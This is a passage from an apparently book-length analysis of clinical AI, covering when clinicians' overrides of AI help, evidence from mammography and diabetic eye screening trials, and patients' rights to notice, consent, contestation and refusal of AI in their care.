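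Larger collections of studies show mixed results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI improved clinicians' performance, and helped juniors more than seniors. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* puts the average gain at seven percentage points and reports that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. That figure supports the second premise less than it seems to, because a team that failed to beat both may have lost to the clinician and not to the AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

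Emanuel and his co-authors also rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. According to epocrates' summary, combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the same research, objects that most of the experiments did not tell participants after each case whether they had been right. Without that information, people can hardly learn when to overrule a tool. But doctors often don't get it either, so the meta-analysis may still describe ordinary practice quite well.

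The second premise is therefore plausible for some diagnostic tasks in which all the information comes as text, and better models will probably make it true of more tasks. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that radiology is an exception, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists.

### When overrides help

Even where AI is more accurate than clinicians on average, their overrides can still help if they pick the right cases. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that clinicians correct, and *f* the share of the AI's right answers that they overturn. Overrides then put right *c* × *e* of all cases and spoil *f* × (1 − *e*), so they raise accuracy only if

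*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose clinicians correct 40% of the AI's errors and overturn 5% of its right answers. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Correct without overrides | Correct with overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 800 | 840 |
| 10% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 900 | 895 |
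| 2% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 980 | 939 |

The same clinicians add 40 correct decisions when the AI errs in 20% of cases, but lose five when it errs in 10%. Their break-even point is an AI error rate of *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 11%. At an error rate of 2%, they would improve on the AI's accuracy only if they overturned fewer than about 1 in 120 of its correct answers.

Real clinicians would probably change their behaviour as the AI improved. They might overturn fewer of its right answers as they came to trust it, but they might also correct fewer of its errors, because those that remained would be harder to spot. If they don't adjust, improving the AI has a limited effect. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports a simulation in which some nurses rarely deferred to the AI. If those nurses were right no more than 70% of the time on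 their own, no improvement in the AI could bring the team's error rate below 10%.

A hospital can apply the condition without knowing any of the three rates, by following up the cases in which clinicians overrode the AI and counting how often the clinicians were right and how often the AI was. In the study of ear images described earlier, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were wrong about twice as often as they were right, so their rejections probably lowered accuracy.

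An error count gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with data from German breast screening. Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a panel of colleagues, who recalled 1,905 women for more tests and found breast cancer in 20 of them.

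The radiologists caused 1,885 needless recalls to find 20 cancers, which is a bad result if each mistake counts the same. But most of those recalls led only to further imaging, and 82 women had a biopsy. The radiologists' decisions were worthwhile if missing one cancer is worse than recalling about 94 healthy women. People can reasonably disagree about that, and it can't be decided from accuracy figures. Some of the 8,032 cases weren't deliberate overrides, because often only one of the two radiologists had the AI's tag on screen.

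### Test cases and real patients

One reply to the accuracy argument is that test cases differ from real patients, because in a test case somebody has already questioned the patient, chosen what matters and written it down. The physician Sumant Ranji adds, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that improving a measurable step in care often fails to improve the result. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which clinical officers' documented diagnoses and treatment plans improved but treatment failures did not fall significantly.

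This is a good reason not to remove clinicians based on written cases, but a weaker reason to believe that their overrides help, because the evidence for teams of clinicians and AI has the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged teams by short-term performance on a task rather than by what happened to patients.

This objection would no longer hold if AI outperformed doctors in trials with real patients, though the part about examining patients in person would last longer. A doctor can press on a painful abdomen and notice that the patient is frightened, and TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* quotes a researcher who considers some physical examination hard or impossible for AI. That is a reason for a person to examine the patient and report the findings, but it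 doesn't follow that the same person should overrule the AI's conclusion.

### What the patient wants

Another reply challenges the first premise. Suppose an AI correctly tells an 84-year-old man that he has a slow-growing prostate cancer and that surgery would remove it. He may prefer to leave it alone and avoid the risk of incontinence. Unlike the diagnosis, which is a matter of fact, the right decision about surgery depends on what he cares about. In his Hindustan Times article, the doctor Rajiva Gupta makes a similar point about treatments that patients can't afford, can't tolerate or don't want.

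This reply holds however accurate AI becomes. The first premise is sound for questions such as whether a bone is broken, but it needs rewording for most treatment decisions, where health services owe patients the decision that best fits their aims. However, the reply supports giving the final say to the patient, and a clinician who overrules the AI because she would not want surgery herself serves the patient no better than the AI does. Software could also ask the patient about his aims, perhaps taking more time than a clinic allows.

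### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of clinician override also argue that a person must answer for each decision. At present the law mostly assumes a supervising clinician, and Axios notes that liability for AI errors remains largely unsettled. But whoever answers for a decision need not have the power to reverse it. When IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, reads an image without a doctor, its manufacturer accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional.

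According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel propose that regulators license autonomous clinical AI somewhat as they license doctors. A regulator could then suspend a system that performed badly, as it can suspend a doctor.

Neither arrangement covers everything patients mean by accountability. If software misses a woman's disease, she may want compensation, but she will also want somebody to explain what happened and reopen her case. A clinic can give that job to a named person who has access to the records and authority to order a new examination. Patients will need such a person however accurate the software becomes. Having someone sign every output does not meet that need, especially if the signer lacks effective control.

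### Errors that repeat

Software that misreads one kind of scan harms patients in every clinic that uses it, not just the patients of one doctor. This doesn't by itself make the software worse than doctors if it makes fewer errors overall, since 50 identical errors hurt no more people than 50 different ones. But repeated errors may all fall on the same group of patients, and a second opinion from the same model will probably confirm them.

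When Ferber and colleagues changed the sex of the simulated patients in 80 cases, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. The drop was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for testing six such changes, and they describe MIRA's performance as stable. That description is too generous for a drop this large in so few cases. A larger test could show whether the drop was due to chance before any hospital relied on the system.

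People and AI tend to make different errors, so people can catch errors that AI repeats. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an experiment with written cases in which groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate. Pooling their answers prevents any one member from overruling the rest, but asking several doctors about every patient would be expensive.

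The benefit also depends on members judging separately. Everett and colleagues instructed their software to analyse each case independently, but the physician's analysis seems to have influenced the software's when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Designers who want an independent second opinion should keep the physician's diagnoses hidden from the model.

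The problem of repeated errors remains as AI improves, and may grow if more clinics come to use the same few models. Letting doctors override the AI case by case is a poor defence, because a doctor who sees one odd result can't tell that 300 other clinics have had the same one. To find these errors, somebody has to collect results from many clinics and compare them by group. Central control of a model spreads its errors to every clinic that uses it, but also lets the maker correct them everywhere at once.

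### Insurance against rare failure

The last reply is that a faulty update or a new type of scanner might suddenly make good software unreliable, and patients would then need clinicians who could take over. On this view, letting clinicians override the software is worth losing a few right answers in normal times to avoid a disaster.

In the figures used earlier, the AI errs in 2% of cases and clinicians' overrides lose a net 41 right answers per 1,000. If a fault raised the error rate to 50%, the same clinicians would correct 200 errors and overturn 25 right answers, a net gain of 175. Constant review would therefore improve accuracy overall only if the software were faulty more than about 19% of the time. Failures that kill patients would justify more review than this calculation suggests, but a hospital would have stopped using software that failed that often.

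Keeping clinicians able to take over from the AI requires much less than having them do so for every patient. The hospital needs a way to notice when the software fails and staff who can still do the work. Clinicians could read a random sample of cases without AI each week, which would keep them in practice and measure how accurate the software still was. In this form, the insurance argument still holds as accuracy rises, because even software that almost never fails can stop working, and by then fewer people may remember how to manage without it.

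### Limits set in advance

Machines already do some medical tasks entirely. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalls in the TechTarget article that he used to count blood cells under a microscope, which took 30 minutes to an hour per patient. A machine now does it more accurately. Shah considers this true collaboration, since the machine does work for him instead of adding advice for him to judge.

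Insulin dosing needs closer control because a wrong dose can kill. With UpDoc, the clinician exercises that control beforehand by setting a maximum dose and deciding what the app should do about low or high blood glucose that is not an emergency. The maximum limits the harm from a miscalculation even if nobody notices the error. If she sets it at 40 units, for example, the app cannot instruct the patient to take 60.

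This arrangement works only if the clinician really chose the limit. The FDA-authorised update plan lets the company change the default target range for fasting blood glucose and the number of readings the software averages, though it must tell users about such changes. A busy clinician who accepts every default is relying more on the company's judgement than her own, so the set-up screen should be designed as carefully as an override button. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", so the clearance rests on software documentation, usability tests and similarity to an earlier product, with no trial of whether patients' blood glucose improved.

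### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another way to divide the work is for software to decide the cases where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a clinician. Christian Leibig and colleagues tested this approach, which they called "decision referral", on past mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. It did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

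AI-supported screening in Germany found 17.6% more cancers than standard screening. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the software tagged as normal, which were more than half of the total, it would still have found 16.7% more, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%. The estimate needs confirmation from a randomised trial because Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study, and radiologists chose when to use it.

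The Swedish MASAI trial did randomise women, but it took a more cautious approach in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

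*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main results. It covers nearly 106,000 women and counts *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
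| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers than screening without AI, and it succeeded. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The university reported fewer missed cancers in its headline, but chance could easily explain the difference.

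The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many women benefited. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up could show how many cancers belong to each group.

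MASAI is strong evidence for using software to set how much human attention a case gets. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the decisions radiologists still made helped.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetic eye screening gives the AI more say, because in many clinics no doctor looks at the images before the patient gets a result. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 after a study of 900 patients in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The system determines only whether a patient should see an eye specialist. The specialist examines the patient before treating anything, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case may go untreated until the next screening.

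For many of these patients, the alternative to the software is no examination at all, so the question of who should have the final say matters little to them. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins clinics, patients at risk were more likely to reach eye care when the clinic used autonomous screening. One of the researchers says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) that an immediate result with clear instructions convinces patients that they need care. The team has yet to show that the screening preserves sight.

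Performance can be much worse where conditions are harder. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff did not widen patients' pupils with drops and could not retake an image once the software had rejected it. Staff could not get images from 10.5% of patients, and the software could not analyse the images of another 26.1%. When it gave a result, it overstated the disease in 41.0% of patients and understated it in 4.8%, compared with an eye doctor's examination.

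Getting usable images depended heavily on who operated the camera. One nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of her patients and another from 3.3%. A medical student's share of unusable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to none on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Training and regular practice for camera operators might therefore help these patients more than a more accurate algorithm would.

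Patients without a result were older on average, and of the 63 with severe disease in the left eye, 37% yielded no image. A clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would miss many of the patients at greatest risk. Johns Hopkins refers patients after a non-diagnostic result as well as after a positive one. This rule is safer but can create a lot of work. If the German hospital had referred everyone who had no result or whom the software rated as having moderate or severe disease, it would have sent 472 of the 875 patients (54%) to a specialist.

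## Telling patients about AI, asking consent and allowing refusal

Most medical AI is invisible to the people it affects. Patients at an automated eye screening can at least see the camera, but the woman with the cough did not know that her record contained a breast cancer risk score.

A patient could want four separate things from a clinic that uses AI software in her care. *Notice* means the clinic tells her that software computed a score. An *explanation* means it also tells her how the score is used, for instance that her doctor considers it when deciding on extra imaging. *Consent* means the clinic computes the score only after she agrees. A *right to refuse* means she can decline the software, or have a person review its result, without losing the rest of her care.

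A clinic can tell patients about AI, ask for their consent or let them refuse it without doing the other two. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* states that "information is not agency, and consent is not contestability." A poster about AI in a hospital lobby gives some notice, but a patient who reads it still doesn't know whether AI read her scan or whom to ask.

### The argument from informed consent

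*Informed consent* is permission that people give freely, knowing and understanding what matters to the choice. The usual argument for telling patients about AI starts there:

1. Clinicians must disclose whatever is material to a reasonable patient's decision, meaning important enough to affect it.
2. Many patients say that the use of AI matters to them.
3. So clinicians must disclose that they use AI.

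*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable physician would. The law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. The reasonable-patient standard is ethically better because the patient has to live with the decision.

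The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weaker. Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity, also print a computer's interpretation of the tracing. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) point out in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors don't usually discuss this software with patients, even though it affects treatment. Surgeons don't usually discuss their choice of suture either, and they wouldn't owe every patient an explanation even if a survey found that most patients wanted one. But some sutures are made from animal tissue, and a surgeon who knows that a patient objects to animal products should tell the patient this.

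Telling patients about an AI scribe, which records the visit and drafts the doctor's note, matters because they might speak less freely or ask the doctor to turn it off. Disclosure may matter even more when an AI chooses between treatments. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (Hatherley, 2024) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality. A patient who puts quality of life first has good reason to ask how much the software influenced her doctor's advice.

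Hatherley nevertheless rejects the argument, on the grounds that surveys can't settle what is material. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. This example defeats the simple form of the argument. He also doubts that a *reasonable* patient would be put off by AI, because he considers it irrational to avoid algorithms even when they perform better.

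That second objection applies only to software that performs better. Few AI devices have outcome data, so a patient's wariness may be well informed. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) adds that people from groups poorly represented in a model's training or test data can have sound reasons to doubt that it works for them.

A sounder test for disclosure is whether knowing about the AI would give a reasonable patient grounds to choose or act differently. By that test, clinicians would have to disclose an AI scribe or an AI that recommends treatment, but rarely one that reads ECGs.

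### Consent, notice or neither

Mello, Char and Xu propose a similar test in *JAMA*. A health organisation asks how likely the tool is to cause physical harm, allowing for the chance that a clinician catches its errors. It also asks whether patients who are told about the tool could usefully respond by opting out or changing their behaviour. If the risk and the scope for a useful response are both high, the organisation asks for consent. If only one is high, it notifies patients, and if both are low, it doesn't have to do either.

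The paper recommends telling patients when AI has drafted an email. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* reproduces the paper's sample consent for an AI scribe. The same two questions apply to the other rows in this table.

| Case | Risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECG reader, with a doctor checking the tracing | Low | Very little | Neither |
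| Choice of suture | Low | Very little, usually | Neither |
| AI-drafted email from the doctor | Low to moderate | Question anything odd | Notice |
| AI scribe | Usually modest | Decline, pause it, check the note | Consent |
| AI that recommends one of two treatments | High | Choose the other, seek a second opinion | Consent |

An AI scribe's risk of physical harm would rarely justify asking for consent. The better reason for asking is that the scribe records a private conversation, and a test that counts only physical harm leaves out privacy.

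Telling patients about every tool has drawbacks too. Patients entering hospital already receive more information than they can absorb. They also rate AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' own, but rate the same messages lower once they learn that AI was involved. A hospital that doesn't notify patients at the bedside can still be open about its tools. According to the Greenwall Foundation, Mello and colleagues want organisations to be transparent about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it.

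Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on the framework, finds three weaknesses in it. The "neither" group depends on clinicians catching errors, though Mello, Char and Xu concede that automation bias and lack of time may prevent this. The framework also treats patients as too overloaded to hear about AI but able to check its work. Finally, hospitals may be unable to judge the risks. In a 2025 survey cited in the commentary, only 8% of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that can't assess a tool will be tempted to put it in the "neither" group, which requires no action.

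The first and third criticisms are convincing. The experiments on reliance show that clinicians miss many errors, so a hospital should measure how many its own staff catch before it calls the remaining risk low. It could also publish a list of the tools it doesn't tell patients about, with a reason for each. The second is weaker, because a daughter who couldn't follow a list of 40 tools may still notice that an AI-written nursing note leaves out her mother's allergy, if she knows to look.

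Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) limits its framework to tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in healthcare. Six months later, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic that covers prescription renewals for 192 drugs.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose a framework that considers a tool's autonomy, its reliability and the sensitivity of its data. They recommend written disclosure for low-risk tools and a full discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives for high-risk ones, including systems that act alone. For tools in between, they recommend *assent*, a simple yes like the one a nurse gets before inserting a drip. They place AI scribes in this middle group, which seems right, because patients need a real chance to refuse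 a scribe but don't need a full discussion of it.

### What patients say they want

Mello, Char and Xu cite surveys in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be told about AI use in their care. In these surveys, 60% would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

*Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 226 hospital patients just before their CT or MRI scans at one Alabama centre in 2024. About 90% wanted to know if AI had been applied to their images, and 91% supported a right to opt out even if doctors thought the AI helpful. Still, 86% wanted AI that could find disease a doctor would otherwise miss.

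The wording probably raised some of these figures. The "yes" option on opting out read "Yes, patients deserve the right to opt-out", which is hard to disagree with. The researchers didn't record how many people declined to take part. Two-thirds of participants said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine.

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey and covers far more countries, but it has less information about disclosure. It includes answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients generally supported AI but preferred systems that can explain their results and wanted physicians to lead decisions. Attitudes varied with patients' backgrounds. The hospitals surveyed patients who were convenient to reach, so the results do not represent any country's patients.

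Stein and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils in one US hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 4.48 on informing all patients about AI, 3.33 on letting patients opt out, and 1.38 on giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions. The 3.33 average could mean that most had no strong view or that they were split. All but one were white and 17 had a degree. People who volunteer to advise a hospital may also trust it more than most patients do, which may be one reason they cared less about opting out than the patients in Alabama.

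Some patients don't want to be told about AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber whose tools were none of his business, but another wanted to know when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. A short notice with more detail on request would suit both.

The findings also conflict on what to tell patients when a doctor overrules the software. Stein and colleagues conclude that the doctor need not mention it, because patients expect doctors to overrule the software. But 90.5% of the Alabama patients wanted the doctor's report to explain such a disagreement. In the thyroid case described earlier, where a tool flagged a nodule that looked benign to the endocrinologist, the patient might reasonably choose a biopsy if she knew about the flag, so the doctor should tell her about it and explain the reasons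 for discounting it.

None of these surveys tested what people do with the information. A hospital could find out by telling randomly chosen patients about a tool and comparing their decisions with those of patients who receive the usual care.

### When disclosure becomes an excuse

Hatherley is more worried that disclosure would protect hospitals and developers instead of patients. If a sepsis model often fails on elderly patients, the hospital should fix it or stop using it. If the hospital mentions the problem on a form and keeps using the model, patients face the same danger, but the hospital can now cite the form in its defence.

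Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it does with surgery, but can't make a faulty tool acceptable. They compare a mental health chatbot, which a patient can decline before booking therapy, with a sepsis alarm built into the record system, which neither the patient nor the clinician can usually avoid. Both must first be safe, effective and fair. Patients can then decide whether to use the chatbot, but they have no similar decision to make about the alarm.

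This is a good argument against using consent as a substitute for testing, but it doesn't show that patients should be told nothing. A hospital can test the alarm properly and tell patients it exists. It can leave any waiver of liability out of the notice, so that nobody can use the patient's signature as a defence.

Hatherley replies that adequate safeguards, such as heat maps, model cards, silent trials and audits, would make disclosure unnecessary. Some of these are weaker than he suggests. Heat maps did little to expose the biased model in the pneumonia experiment, and certified US health record software will soon no longer need model cards. Patients therefore still carry some of the risk, whether or not anyone tells them about it.

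He also compares AI to the textbooks and half-remembered lectures that shape a doctor's judgement, none of which she has to disclose. Stein and colleagues answer that AI tools tend to prompt an action, often arrive without the doctor asking for them, and are supported by uneven evidence. This answer works for a program that recommends a drug but less well for one that summarises an article at the doctor's request.

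Hatherley asks only whether a clinician who says nothing about AI has wronged the patient, and leaves open whether telling her would be better. A doctor may not know every tool that runs in the hospital's software, so it makes sense to give the hospital the main duty to inform patients.

### Contesting a result

Telling patients about AI is of little use if they think the software is wrong and have no way to challenge it. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients have a right to contest an AI diagnosis effectively, which requires more than being allowed to disagree. They base this right on people's rights to privacy and to protect themselves against discrimination and harm.

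They list 13 pieces of information under four headings: the personal data the system used, the system's possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and clinicians. For example, a patient could learn that the system counted her as a smoker because of an old record, and have the record corrected. She could also ask which other diagnoses were possible and what new finding would change the result. Giving patients this information doesn't require tracing the model's internal workings.

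Ploug and Holm don't expect doctors to explain all 13 items to everyone, since most patients will never contest anything. But patients can't contest advice they don't know about, so they think doctors must always tell patients when they have used an AI system's advice. This rule is stricter than Mello, Char and Xu's and seems excessive for an ECG reader, though a line in the test report would meet it with almost no effort.

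The other items are harder to supply because many hospitals will know about a model's training data and bias tests only if their contracts require the vendor to tell them.

### Refusing AI

Contesting a result can correct an error after the software has run. Ploug and Holm have also defended a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, which would let patients prevent the software from being used at all. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers diagnosis performed entirely by AI, from a strong version, which covers any diagnosis that involves AI.

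They argue partly that patients should be able to act on rational concerns about society, such as the fear that AI will take control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that people also have rational concerns about managed care, through which US insurers control treatment and costs, and that nobody thinks this gives them a right to refuse it. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this ground for it, because somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. A patient's interest in her own privacy and safety is a simpler basis and doesn't require her to hold any view about society.

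Refusals are easier to honour when a hospital can still do more of its work without AI. If 2% of the women offered AI-supported screening in the Swedish MASAI trial had refused it, and two radiologists had read their mammograms in the usual way, the screening service would have lost only about 2% of the reading time that AI saved. But Hatherley points out that machine learning may become part of the MRI scanner itself, and a hospital can't reasonably keep a second scanner for people who object. Refusals would also become much harder to honour once a hospital no longer had enough radiologists for the older method.

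Temsah and colleagues usefully distinguish between patients who ask a hospital to refrain from something and patients who ask for resources that others also need. A patient who says "don't send my data to that company" has a strong claim, but the claim is weaker if the patient wants a separate team and workflow.

Refusing AI can also harm the patient. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI, so a woman who declines it probably has a lower chance that screening will find a dangerous cancer. The clinic should tell her this before she decides, but it should respect her refusal, just as it would if she refused beneficial surgery.

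Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, acknowledge that a patient who refuses AI loses its benefits and does nothing to correct its errors. They also expect people to feel more pressure to accept AI as its benefits grow. They therefore propose a right to an independent second opinion, possibly from another AI system.

For many patients, a second opinion would be more useful than refusal. A second opinion from software would also be inexpensive, and fast enough for some urgent cases in which nobody has time to find another physician. But similar models can make the same errors, so a hospital that offers an AI second opinion should first check how often the two systems are wrong about the same patients.

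### What the law requires

US law on disclosure varies by state. California's AB 3030 applies to clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients. According to Fox News, they must include a clear disclaimer and tell patients how to reach a human health professional. The statute exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. This exemption relies on the same assumption about human review as Mello, Char and Xu's framework, and it might cover a doctor who only glances at a draft before sending it.

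UC San Diego Health tells patients when AI helped draft a message, even if a doctor has reviewed it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* quotes its notice: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. The notice is short and gives the patient someone to write back to. However, if the software attaches the same sentence to every draft, some patients will read that a doctor edited a message she sent unchanged.

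*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires health workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely. Read literally, this covers an AI that interprets an ECG, for which the *JAMA* framework would require nothing. In the paper's focus groups, with a total of 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about notifying patients.

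Europe's main change in 2026 is a duty to tell patients when they are interacting directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required this since August 2. The duty took effect even though the Act's high-risk rules were delayed. Italy's Law 132/2025 is broader and requires that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care.

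A patient's right to refuse AI is harder to find in law than a duty to inform patients about it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) found no explicit patient right against automated medical decisions in the law of the EU or the Council of Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest some automated decisions, but how far this applies in medicine depends on how much a human was involved in the decision.

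### Recording the visit

The clearest dispute over consent so far involves an AI scribe. Jose Saucedo is suing over a routine examination at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025. He alleges that an AI application on his doctor's phone recorded the visit without his knowledge. According to *Your Doctor's AI Is Listening* (2026), a blog post about the case, he later read in his medical notes that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented", and he says neither was true.

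California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but the rules differ between states, as MedBound Times notes. The allegations are unproven. The software may have invented the sentence in the notes, or it may have come from a template that somebody set up for every visit. Either way, a designer can prevent such an error by having the software write "consented" only after someone has recorded the patient's answer, the time and the name of the person who asked.

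Consent matters partly because recording can change what patients say. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) describes a study of 18 clinicians and 103 patients at a US academic health centre. About 75% of patients were comfortable with AI documentation, rising to 82% once they had basic information about it. But patients were more likely to hold back about mental health, sexual health and illegal activity. A doctor who never hears about a patient's drug use could prescribe something dangerous, even if the note is accurate.

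Asking for consent once, at registration, is not enough. TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* recommends asking patients to opt in, explaining how they can withdraw, and letting them accept an AI scribe for some visits and decline it for more sensitive ones. Patients should also be able to have the doctor pause the recording during a visit.

### A notice that patients can use

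Mello lists six things that a notice should cover: that the organisation uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the organisation thinks it improves care, how it monitors performance, and what choice the patient has. The list is sensible, but a notice that gave all six equal space would be too long for a waiting room. The patient's choice should come near the top, and the details of monitoring can go on a linked page. A notice for a scribe might read:

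> With your agreement, an AI program will record today's visit and write a first draft of your doctor's notes. You can say no, or ask us to pause it at any time. If you do, your doctor will type the notes instead, and your care will stay the same. The program sometimes mishears or leaves things out, so your doctor checks the draft. You can also tell us if you find a mistake. [Company] deletes the recording after [number] days.

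The last sentence has to be true. A company that wants to keep recordings to improve its product should ask for separate consent. If it wants them for research, further protections apply.

When to tell patients about AI depends on the tool. Patients prefer to hear about AI scribes early. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that 57% wanted to be told face to face and 45% accepted email, so a clinic could send the notice before the visit and have someone ask again in the room. A notice about an AI-drafted message belongs in the message itself. If software recommends a treatment, the doctor should say so while the patient is still choosing, because a form signed at admission won't help the patient weigh the advice. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait.

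Temsah and colleagues set out how a clinician should respond when a patient refuses AI. The clinician asks what the patient objects to, explains where AI contributes to her care, works out which uses the patient can safely avoid, and describes the alternatives and their drawbacks. The clinician then records what they agreed and follows it as far as possible. Asking about the objection first can save trouble, because a patient who says "no AI" may mind only that a company stores her voice, and be happy for software to check her prescriptions for dangerous interactions.

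When a patient refuses an AI scribe, the software has to carry out that refusal. If staff record it only in a typed note, the next doctor may start the scribe without seeing the note. A setting in the patient's record could stop the scribe from starting until she changes her mind. When a patient asks for a person to review a result, the clinic should tell her who will do it and by when. The reviewer should reach a conclusion before looking at what the AI found.

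A clinic can check whether patients are able to refuse AI in practice by counting how often the software ran despite a refusal, and by comparing waiting times between patients who refuse and those who accept. If patients who refuse wait three weeks longer for the same scan, most of them will soon stop refusing.

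## Patients' values and patients' part in design

A patient can keep a piece of software out of her own care by refusing it, but her refusal doesn't change what it recommends for other patients. Its developers have already decided what should count as a good result, usually without asking the people who will live with it.

### What a ranking takes for granted

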